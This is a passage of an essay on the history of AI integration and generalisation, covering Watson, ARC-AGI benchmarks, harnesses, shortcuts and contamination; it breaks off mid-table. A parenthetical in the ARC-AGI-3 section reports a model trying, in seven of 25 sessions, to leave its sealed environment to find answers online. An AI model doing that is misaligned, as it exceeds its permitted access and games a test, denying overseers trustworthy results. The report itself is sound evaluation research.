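Fodor modeled central thought on science, in which a finding in one field can overturn a theory in another. But it takes a great many scientists decades to make such connections, and one doctor with ten minutes may never think of the pigeons. If people only make good guesses about what is relevant, and often miss things, a machine needs to do no better. Current language models make such guesses: any word in their input can affect how they process any other, and training determines which ones do. They make mistakes, but they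 show that a machine can learn a usable sense of relevance without engineers listing the connections, which his argument made look hopeless.

### Watson

IBM's Watson, which won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, is a better test of the integration argument than Soar because it combined many parts that worked well. It finished with $77,147, while its two opponents, the most successful players in the show's history, had $24,000 and $21,600.

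Watson first analysed the clue to work out what kind of answer it called for. Several programs then searched a large stored library and produced a long list of candidate answers. More than a hundred scoring methods examined each candidate, so one might check whether the dates fitted and another whether a passage had the same grammatical structure as the clue. Watson combined the scores into a single confidence figure, using weights learned from thousands of old clues with known answers, and pressed the buzzer if the figure was high enough.

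Watson's weights were fitted to the quiz. In one final round, the category was US cities, and the clue described a city with one airport named after a war hero and another after a battle. Watson answered Toronto. Its developers said that category titles on the show are often loose or punning, so Watson had learned not to rely on them. A person who had learned the same thing would still have ruled out Toronto because it is in Canada.

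IBM then took Watson into medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a version to advise cancer doctors and shelved it before doctors used it to treat patients. IBM sold hospitals another version, which doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York had trained. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations, including one to give a drug that can cause serious bleeding to a hypothetical patient who was already bleeding severely. The training had relied largely on invented cases. Results were better at some hospitals. At one in Bangalore, Watson's advice on breast cancer agreed with that of the hospital's specialists in 93 per cent of cases, although agreement doesn't show that patients did better.

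A quiz clue is a sentence or two long and has one accepted answer, usually found in an encyclopedia. A patient's record is full of abbreviations and gaps, and specialists may disagree about the best treatment. IBM could reuse Watson's general design, but it had to replace the scoring methods and their weights with medical ones, and there was no archive of thousands of patients with agreed answers to fit them to.

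So an assembly of strong parts can be as narrow as any one of them. A defender of the integration argument could object that Watson pooled its parts' results without integrating the parts. Each scoring method sent a number to the final stage, and no method's result changed how another interpreted the clue. That is a fair description of Watson, but "integration" then has to mean more than having parts contribute to a joint decision, and in 2011 nobody had a system that integrated its parts well in this stronger sense.

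### Tricky cognitive synergy

Four months after Watson's win, Goertzel and Wigmore, who were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with general capability, offered an explanation for why they had so little to show. *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011) starts from the problem that researchers could imagine tests for a finished system, such as getting a university degree, but not for one that was halfway there. For every intermediate test they considered, from making coffee in a stranger's kitchen to answering questions about a story, some experts thought it captured the core of the problem and others thought a narrow program could fake it.

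Their explanation begins with cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on several components helping one another. Suppose there are ten. A system with all ten is as capable as a person, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. Goertzel and Wigmore did not think anyone could draw up an actual list of ten, and they expected different designs to need different parts. The example is meant to show that capability stays low as most of the components are added, then rises steeply with the last few.

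They then added the stronger assumption that, for any given task, some program much simpler than six of the ten components does the task much better than those six would. They called the combination "tricky" cognitive synergy. A component that has to exchange information with nine others must be more flexible, and therefore more complicated, than one that works alone. In their own project, OpenCog, they had found that making a process fit tightly with the rest of the system usually took more work than building a similar one to stand by itself.

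If both assumptions hold, then on any test, some simple narrow program will beat a partly complete general system. Goertzel and Wigmore, who admitted that they had proved nothing, therefore wrote that developers should not worry much about producing impressive intermediate results. They compared a partial system to two-thirds of a brain, which may not be much use either.

Projects with the right design and projects with a hopeless one would look the same until the end. Goertzel and Wigmore denied that they were trying to avoid having their software tested, and there is no reason to doubt them, but their hypothesis could be used to excuse almost any lack of results. In the discussion below the post, Russell Wallace suggested testing each system on many different tasks. A checkers program would then get full marks on one task and nothing on the others, while even a mediocre general system would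 score some points on every task. Goertzel answered that the ranking would depend on how much weight each task carried. That is true when two systems are fairly close, but weighting wouldn't put the checkers program ahead of the general system. Wallace's proposal fails only if a partly built general system scores nearly zero on everything, which is what the ten-component example assumes.

Brains fit the example badly. Damage to a small region can leave a person unable to form new memories but still able to talk, do sums and play the piano. Brains also evolved through intermediate stages, and the animals at each stage had to survive. A neuropsychologist, Tom Michael, gave Goertzel and Wigmore some support in the comments, writing that planning relies on many processes in different parts of the brain, so damage to any of several areas can impair it. Synergy of this kind may well be common in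 particular abilities without making the whole brain useless until its last part is in place.

### The games of ARC-AGI-3

For a long time, nobody could test this cleanly, because connecting parts differently usually meant rebuilding them. With a language model, an experimenter can leave the trained network unchanged and change only the harness, the software around it. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), a paper on how to define the term, leaves open how to measure a harness's contribution apart from the model's. The closest anyone has come to measuring it is a series of 2026 results on a set of video games.

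The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, made the games to succeed two sets of static puzzles and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar objects, and nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and lets the player find out what the controls do, and later ones combine what the player has learned. Goertzel and Wigmore had listed almost the same task, learning an arbitrary video game from experience, among the tests that some experts thought a narrow program could fake.

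Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models over the internet, and the other 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition. The private games are considerably harder and mostly use different mechanics, so scores on the public and semi-private sets come from two different tests.

The score depends on how many moves the player needs. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and ranked those who finished a level by their number of moves. The person in the middle, or just above it, set the human baseline for that level. If the baseline is *h* moves and the machine takes *a*, the machine's score for the level is

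(*h* ÷ *a*)²,

with *h* ÷ *a* limited to 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut cannot distort the total. A machine that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Private reasoning and calculations cost nothing, because only moves in the game count. Later levels also carry more weight: level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. Suppose a machine plays a five-level game, equals the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) ÷ 15, or about 47 per cent.

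A score of 100 per cent therefore means playing every level of every game about as efficiently as a fairly good beginner. Most people would score well below that. ARC Prize kept a game if at least two of its ten testers finished it, so "humans can solve 100%" means somebody solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. OpenAI later estimated from the logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public set.

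When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that those two models did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18 per cent.

### The same model with a better memory

In July, OpenAI's engineers wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, had scored only 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness. The model writes private reasoning before each move, but the harness discarded it right after the move. On the next turn, the model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again. Once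 the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning in the record. The other, called compaction, had the model replace a long record with a summary and continue from that. On the public set, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent while it produced about a sixth as much text. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, it finished all six levels.

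OpenAI was testing its own product with its own software, but ARC Prize then ran a similar comparison on the harder, semi-private games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September, reports a newer model's scores in two harnesses. In the standard one, Astra could carry forward only the notes it had written. The other preserved Astra's reasoning state from turn to turn and compacted long records. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

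| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Reasoning preserved and compacted |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

At high effort, the better score also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $40,705. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer moves than the median tester on 96 per cent of levels.

Squaring exaggerates the gap between 54.8 and 99.9, so a score of 54.8 doesn't necessarily mean that a machine only half-understood the games. A machine that finished every level with about 35 per cent more moves than the baseline would also score 54.8. The total alone doesn't show how much of Astra's shortfall came from wasted moves and how much from levels it never finished.

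With only its own notes, Astra scored much better when it reasoned more. When its reasoning was preserved, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that it scored 96.7 per cent even with effort set to none. That is odd if preserved reasoning was what mattered, because there should have been little to preserve at that setting. Compaction may have produced much of the improvement by keeping a usable summary of the whole game. Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI published separate scores for the two changes.

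Constantin's headline overstates the case for the harness. As the article explains, the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 was unfair because the two models used different harnesses. In the standard harness, on the same semi-private games, Astra scored 62.7 and Sol 7.8. The better model therefore added 55 points, more than the 36 that the better harness added to Astra's score at the same effort level.

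### Harnesses that write programs

Other teams did more than preserve the model's earlier reasoning. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a working program. Schema checks the program against every move so far, has the model correct it where the two differ, and tests plans in the program before making real moves. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35 per cent on the public set. This figure is somewhat inflated because the team used a higher effort setting to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result.

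A developer, Jeremy Berman, got most of the way there with much less. He gave the model a programming tool, a command for making moves and a log file of the game so far, with no advice about how to play. 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title compares harnesses to a rope that ties the model down, puts GPT-5.6 Sol's score in this setup at 73.7 per cent. (In seven of its 25 sessions the model tried to get out of its sealed environment and look for answers online. The environment had no internet connection.) All of the following scores are for this one model on the public set:

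| Software around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning retained and compacted | 38.3% |
| Berman's programming setup | 73.7% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

The effort setting varied between runs, but that can't explain a factor of seven. The network's weights were the same throughout, so the ability to play these games well must in some sense already have been there.

Claude Opus 5 did better still in Berman's setup, scoring 96.2 per cent at a total cost of $540. Without being told to, it wrote 269 programs totalling nearly 12,700 lines. It wrote code to pick out the objects on the screen for all 25 games, a search function for 23, and a simulator of the whole game for nine. NVIDIA reached 100 per cent on the public set with the same model and a harness called AVO, which it had first used to speed up code for graphics chips. AVO keeps a lasting memory of what the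 model has tried, and a supervising process steps in when the model seems stuck. Neither feature is specific to games, so some ways of connecting a model to its own past work are evidently useful for more than one kind of job.

Both NVIDIA's announcement and the Chinese report compare these scores with the 30 per cent that Opus 5 scored in ARC Prize's own testing. That earlier test used the semi-private games, so the newer scores come from both a different harness and an easier test. NVIDIA adds that the two numbers do not measure what AVO contributed.

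Giving a model memory and tools doesn't reliably produce such results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores on the public set from a wide range of designs. OpenClaw, an agent with a memory and the ability to run code, scored 5.2 per cent. DreamTeam, in which six agents with fixed roles worked through shared files, scored 38.1 per cent at a cost of $18,000. DreamTeam is the entry closest to the old idea of assembling specialists, and it scored far lower than one newer model with a log file. But the entries date from different months and used different models, so their scores can't show which design is best.

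*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to ARC Prize's competition that ran a free, downloadable model on a single graphics card. Each agent tested guesses about a game in short bursts of moves, and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out. The entry scored 75.56 on the competition's leaderboard, which is yet another separate test. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component. It's unclear whether this is cognitive synergy, though it sounds like it, because some of those choices changed the model itself, by compressing it and training it further, and a system built to win a contest isn't designed to show what would happen without one of its pieces.

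### What the better connections joined

The 2026 results strongly support the weak form of the integration argument. A model can have an ability that hardly shows until the software around it passes information properly from one step to the next. Anyone who judged GPT-5.6 Sol by its score of 13.3 per cent would have wrongly concluded that it could barely learn a new game.

They support the strong form much less. In OpenAI's test and ARC Prize's, the added connection was a modest piece of software that returned a single trained network's earlier reasoning to it and had it write occasional summaries. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the official harness cut a link that the network had been trained to use, and performance was bound to suffer. Astra doesn't show whether ability appears when someone connects parts that were developed separately, such as a chess program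 and an edge detector. Opus 5 also made most of its own connections. It identified the need for a search function, wrote one and fitted it to the rest, which is work that Newell's successors and Watson's engineers had to do by hand.

Partial systems have also been useful, contrary to the ten-component example. Astra with only its own notes still scored more than half marks. Long before these harnesses existed, people were paying for language models with obvious gaps in memory and planning, because they were good at drafting and programming. Such models didn't always lose to simple narrow programs, either. In OpenAI's 2023 comparison, GPT-4 beat the best earlier systems, including some tuned for a particular benchmark, on six of seven standard benchmarks.

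Goertzel and Wigmore were right that a simple, narrow program can score well on a test. ARC Prize published a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying the moves of human players. It would fail at any game it had no recording of.

Carefully built connections can also fail on new games. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) had models revise their own harnesses after practising on some of the games. The revisions often helped on those games but made little difference, or did some harm, on the others. Of the eighteen final harnesses that were cheaper to run than the originals, only five gained more than five points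 on the unpractised games.

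## Did they fail because each skill broke down on unfamiliar cases?

A harness that helps only on the games its makers used to develop it has failed to generalise. Critics have said the same about the systems behind most of AI's famous wins.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which Chollet defined as how efficiently it learns unfamiliar tasks. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game, whereas a chess program may only record what its programmers worked out. Chollet compared such a program to the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof.

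Developers can make a program more skilled by writing in knowledge by hand, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by supplying more training data. Chollet's example of the second method is a program that stores situations with the right response to each and, when it meets a new situation, looks up the most similar one. With enough examples it could master any video game, because a game can supply unlimited practice. More data would improve its play, but it would still handle new situations by copying the response to the nearest stored one.

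OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet described several degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game has none, because it faces no uncertainty. A program that can tell new photographs of cats from those of dogs, after training on many of both, generalises locally. A robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would generalise broadly. People can also take on tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have done before. In 2019 Chollet thought even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not got beyond local generalisation.

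This explanation doesn't fit every machine that beat humans at a single skill. A calculator can add two numbers that nobody has added before, and a database handles its millionth record as well as its first, but neither is any use for anything else. The explanation works better for perception and games, where a machine has to cope with cases that its makers could not list in advance.

### How the measure works

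Chollet turned his definition into a formula. With some details left out, a system's intelligence is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

value × skill × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Value is how much people care about the task, and skill is the level the system reaches. The other three are amounts of information, which Chollet measures relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough.

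Priors are the fraction of that program that the system already contains, in some form, before it practises. Experience is the total useful new information that practice offers. Difficulty is the fraction of the program that would still be missing if you combined what the system started with and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice. If the test only repeats the practice, the difficulty and the result are both zero.

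Suppose two programs learn a new board game, and the shortest program that plays it well is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 200 of those bits, so their priors are 0.2. For simplicity, assume the difficulty is 0.5 for both, and value and skill are both 1. One program reaches the required level after 10 practice games and the other after 100. Each game provides 40 bits of useful information that is new to the program, or 0.04 of the 1,000 bits.

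| | Practice games | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) | 0.83 |
| Slow learner | 100 | 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 4.0) | 0.12 |

The two programs would tie in a tournament, but by Chollet's measure the fast learner is seven times as intelligent. The slow learner's experience adds up to more than the whole program because information it fails to learn counts again the next time it appears. If a programmer wrote the full strategy into a third program by hand, its priors would be 1 and the difficulty 0, so it would score zero however well it played.

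Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. The numbers above are invented, and any practical test has to use an approximation. The range of tasks is also a choice, as Chollet says, and he chose tasks that matter to people.

Chollet's argument about efficiency matters in practice because new tasks keep turning up, and nobody can collect training data for a task that nobody has thought of yet. But efficiency may not always be what matters. An employer who needs invoices checked doesn't care how many invoices the system saw in training. If developers could use enough training data to make a system skilled at every task that people do, it would be enormously capable and still do badly on Chollet's measure.

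### New photographs of the same things

One way to test generalisation is to build a new test set by the same method as the original. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues at Berkeley did this for ImageNet, the photograph collection on which a machine had beaten a human score in 2015. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could to assemble 10,000 new images. They took pictures from the same website and had online workers check the labels. Every network they tried did worse on the new images. Accuracy on the first guess fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

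The networks ranked almost the same on the new images as on the old, and a gain of one point on the old images went with a gain of slightly more than one on the new. So the networks had not just been tuned to the old test. If they had, the newest ones should have lost the most accuracy on the new images, since researchers had spent years choosing designs by their scores on the old ones.

Logan Engstrom and colleagues found in 2020 that a statistical bias explained much of the drop. Recht's team had matched new images to old ones by the share of workers who agreed with each label. Each image got only a few votes, so some poor pictures got through by luck, and the new set was harder than it looked. Correcting for this shrank a drop of 11.7 points to about 3.6. But the harder pictures don't seem to have troubled people. Shankar and colleagues gave both sets to their five trained human labellers,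 who did equally well on each, while every network lost accuracy.

Later networks coped much better with unfamiliar pictures. OpenAI trained CLIP, a network from 2021, on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP scored 76.2 per cent on the original ImageNet, the same as an older network trained on ImageNet's own photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2 per cent and the older network 25.2. This advantage came partly from CLIP's training data, because the web is full of sketches. When Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained networks of the same type on natural photographs alone, much of the advantage on drawings disappeared. Chollet distinguishes skill gained from extra data in this way from the ability to generalise.

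### Shortcuts

A network can also pass a test by using a shortcut, a rule that works on the usual test cases and fails elsewhere. Robert Geirhos and colleagues looked for one in 2018 by making pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 96 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, named the shape 22 per cent of the time and the texture the rest. Ordinary photographs of elephants show both the outline and the skin, so the network's training did not require it to rely on the outline.

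The preference came from the training images. The researchers repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, and a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. In 2023 a much larger network from Google reached 87 per cent. In 2025 Tom Burgert and colleagues disputed the original diagnosis. They removed one kind of clue at a time from the images, instead of setting two against each other, and concluded that the older networks had relied mainly on small local shapes. On either account, those networks made too little use of the whole outline.

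In medicine, shortcuts can be harder to spot. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About a third of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with roughly one in a hundred from the other. The network could identify almost perfectly which system an image came from, and that alone was a good predictor of the diagnosis. Its accuracy fell on X-rays from a third hospital, where an image's source no longer helped predict pneumonia.

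### Beating the machine that beat everyone

KataGo, a program that learned Go largely by playing against itself, is stronger than any human player. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat it. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacking program got KataGo to build a ring-shaped chain of stones, then surrounded it. KataGo didn't react until it was too late. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat the attacker.

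Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, used the same attack to beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. The attack also worked, less often, against other top Go programs.

KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others. One of the others replaced KataGo's network with a different design. All three defences helped against the original attack, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against each.

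This was an unusually harsh test, because the attacker could play a vast number of games against an unchanging opponent to find a weakness. Human champions may have similar blind spots, but no one can search for them this way. KataGo also still beats everyone in ordinary play. But a person who had lost a ring of stones once would watch for rings afterwards, whereas KataGo had to be retrained, and variations of the attack still beat it.

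### Had the model seen the questions?

Another worry with language models is contamination. They train on much of the public internet, which may include the test questions or close copies of them. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI checked for this in 2024 with GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, by having people write about 1,200 new problems of the same style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and the scores of models that were better at predicting the wording of the old questions tended to drop more. The leading models' scores dropped little or not at all.

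Mingqi Wu and colleagues found more direct evidence in 2025. They gave a model called Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of the text of each question in MATH-500, another common test, and had it continue. It completed more than half of the questions word for word, but when given questions published after its release, it completed none that way.

A model can also learn the usual pattern of such questions without memorising any of them. In 2024 researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school maths problems, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. Scores dropped by as much as 65 percentage points, though o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, lost only about 17.

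A model can't have memorised the answer to an unsolved problem, because nobody has written it down. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with the language model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Contamination was a flaw in several benchmarks, but it can't account for mathematics that did not exist when the model was trained.

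Mathematics may still be a favourable case. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI can reliably take over a kind of task when the training text covers the field well and the task provides a way to check whether an answer is right. Mathematics has a huge literature, and a computer can check a proof. The paper also argues that the reasoning of current models depends on what they know about a field in a way that human reasoning does not. If so, success at proofs would be a poor guide to how models perform in fields with a thin literature or no way to check the result.

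### A test built to prevent the purchase of skill

Chollet designed his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (2019, now called ARC-AGI-1), to hold priors and experience constant. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new grid, with every cell correct. In one puzzle, a red shape slides until it touches a blue one.

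Every puzzle has a different rule, so a system can't practise it in advance, and the small number of examples also limits its experience. To limit priors, Chollet left out words, numerals and pictures of real things. The rules use only knowledge that psychologists think small children already have, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and how to count and compare shapes. He kept some puzzles private so that developers couldn't write the solutions into their systems. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

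Machines did badly on the test for years. Chollet had expected program search to solve it. In this method, a computer tries out combinations of small operations, such as "rotate" or "fill with blue", until one fits all the examples. The winner of the first contest in 2020 used program search and scored 20 per cent. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes only gradual improvement over the following years. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the test's successor, puts the best score by early 2024 at about 34 per cent, although developers had by then scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. GPT-3 had scored zero, and GPT-4o, one of the best models of 2024, scored about 5 per cent.

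Then contestants began training their networks further on each new puzzle's examples before answering, and the top score in the 2024 contest reached 55.5 per cent. That December, a version of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length, scored 75.7 per cent within the cost limit and 87.5 per cent with far more computing. OpenAI had trained the model on some of the public ARC puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in early 2025. It kept the format but dropped the puzzles that a brute-force search could solve, and most of its puzzles combined two or more rules. Its makers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), contest entries must run without internet access on four modest graphics cards and have 12 hours for 240 hidden puzzles, an average of three minutes each.

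NVARC won in 2025 with a score of 24.03 per cent. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won in 2026 with 91.25 per cent. Faisal reports that four teams passed the contest's target of 85 per cent, and that all the winning systems are open for anyone to run. Commercial models, which are not bound by the contest's hardware limits, improved by a similar amount. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 per cent in late 2025. ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's own table, lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent in November 2026, and at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1.

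Better free models must account for part of the contest's jump. Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough for the contest's hardware, scored 42.4 per cent in ARC Prize's ordinary testing, well above the 2025 winner, though on a different set of hidden puzzles. Frieder started from a much larger free model with 176 billion adjustable values, then cut out parts of it and stored much of the rest at three bits per value so that it would fit. The entry returned to program search, with separate copies of the model writing and testing programs for each puzzle and another process reviewing and correcting their answers. It reached 87.22 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard.

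### How little it takes to score

Several tiny systems have also done surprisingly well on these puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It learned only from ARC puzzles, including the worked examples (but not the answers) of those it was tested on, and solved 44 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 set. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues describe, starts afresh on every puzzle, with no other training.

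*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents Case and Danger's AlexNot, a program that uses no neural networks. AlexNot searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It makes random changes to the best candidates so far and uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. It takes 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle.

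| System | Adjustable values | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's network | small | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | no network | – | 13.33% |
| Network in the 2026 contest, trained from scratch | 76 million | – | 35.69% |

The scores come from several sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little. AlexNot's result, for instance, is from the public set, while the third-place system in the 2025 contest scored 12.64 per cent on the private set.

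These systems are awkward for both sides because they learn efficiently but can do nothing except ARC puzzles. They use very little data, so they are impressively efficient by Chollet's measure, and their scores cannot be attributed to training on the contents of the internet. But Chollet's formula averages over a range of tasks, and Vakde's network would score almost nothing over the range of things people do. A high score on the puzzles is therefore weak evidence of general capability unless we know something else about the system. ARC-AGI-2 was harder than ARC-AGI-1 for the smallest networks, as its makers intended, but a network of 76 million values, still tiny beside a language model, solved more than a third of the leaderboard's puzzles.

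Chollet had anticipated this in 2019, when he listed among ARC's weaknesses that its puzzles might overlap too much and that nobody had shown that scores on it predict anything else. He called his hopes for ARC "highly speculative" and compared them to Newell's hopes for chess.

### When the puzzles become familiar

Although the private puzzles stayed secret, developers could train their systems on similar ones. NVARC trained on large numbers of artificial ARC-style puzzles, gaining skill from data in the way Chollet had tried to rule out. The training of commercial models had evidently included the format as well. ARC puzzles are stored as grids of digits, and by convention 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta. When Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, they gave it the digits without mentioning ARC or colours, yet its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta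 (6)". They concluded that its training had included a good deal of ARC data, but could not tell whether that was deliberate or how much it helped.

Keeping a test's puzzles secret protects it from memorised answers, but less so from a model that can generalise slightly beyond what it knows when the hidden puzzles closely resemble thousands of public ones. The public set is even more exposed. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) reports a score of 87.8 per cent on that set for a method that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, but warns that this model and those behind competing results may have seen the puzzles in training.

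The software around a model can be specialised too. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent with a harness that has the model write code for each puzzle, run it and fix the errors. This cost about 38 times as much per puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports an observer's objection that the method was specific to ARC and might not help with real work. Poetiq replied that its puzzle solver was specialised but that the larger system that produced it was general. The reply is reasonable, but a score on ARC can't confirm it, because the score measures only the solver.

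A test of generality can become one more single skill that machines master without becoming generally capable, as happened for a time with ARC-AGI-2. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent on it but did far worse on the games of ARC-AGI-3, partly because of the official test harness.

Chollet's answer is to keep changing the test. He said in 2024, in a remark that he and his colleagues repeat, that general AI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". Each benchmark is therefore temporary. Its makers look for such tasks, developers close the gap, and the makers look again. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that call for new ideas.

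Chollet's criterion would be met if the search for such tasks failed, even though continuing to search can look like moving the goalposts. Meeting it would not fully settle whether machines are generally capable. People might simply have run out of ideas for puzzles, or the things machines still do badly, such as managing a project for a year, might not fit into a test that a volunteer can finish in an afternoon.

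Machines have also caught up faster each time. o3's result came about five years after the release of ARC-AGI-1, while the first scores above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 came less than a year and a half after its release. Machines caught up on ARC-AGI-3 in about six months. Newer models may be better at learning unfamiliar things, or developers may have become quicker at preparing for ARC Prize's tests. Scores from a test's first day help distinguish between these explanations because nobody has had time to prepare, and on ARC-AGI-3 those scores were close to zero.

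## How far does one weak function hold back the whole?

A hotel manager who is excellent with guests, staff and accounts but forgets every booking will soon lose the job. According to the bottleneck explanation, machines were in a similar position. Whether that is right depends on how abilities combine, because a strength can make up for a weakness under some rules but not others.

### Adding, multiplying and taking the minimum

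Suppose an examiner scores a system from 0 to 100 on ten abilities, and it gets 90 on eight of them and 10 on the other two. Its arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 74. Adding up scores this way makes sense for a quiz team, because a point on football is worth as much as a point on opera.

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, which gives about 58. If any score were zero, the result would be zero. Multiplying suits work in which each ability scales the effect of the others. For example, if half of a speaker's statements are true and the audience hears half of those, only a quarter of the statements are both true and heard.

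With eight scores of 90 and two of 10, the harmonic mean is 10 / (8/90 + 2/10), or about 35. If the scores are speeds, this is the average speed of a job with ten equal stages, where most of the time goes on the two slow ones. The minimum is 10, and it fits a system that fails at its weakest part, as a chain does.

All four belong to one family, the generalised mean. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and an exponent *r*, it is

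((*s*₁^*r* + *s*₂^*r* + … + *s*ₙ^*r*) ÷ *n*)^(1/*r*).

The lower the exponent *r*, the less a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *r* is 1, approaches the geometric mean as *r* approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean when *r* is −1, and approaches the minimum as *r* falls without limit.

The choice matters most to someone deciding what to improve. Here are two ways to raise the same system's average by eight points:

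| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
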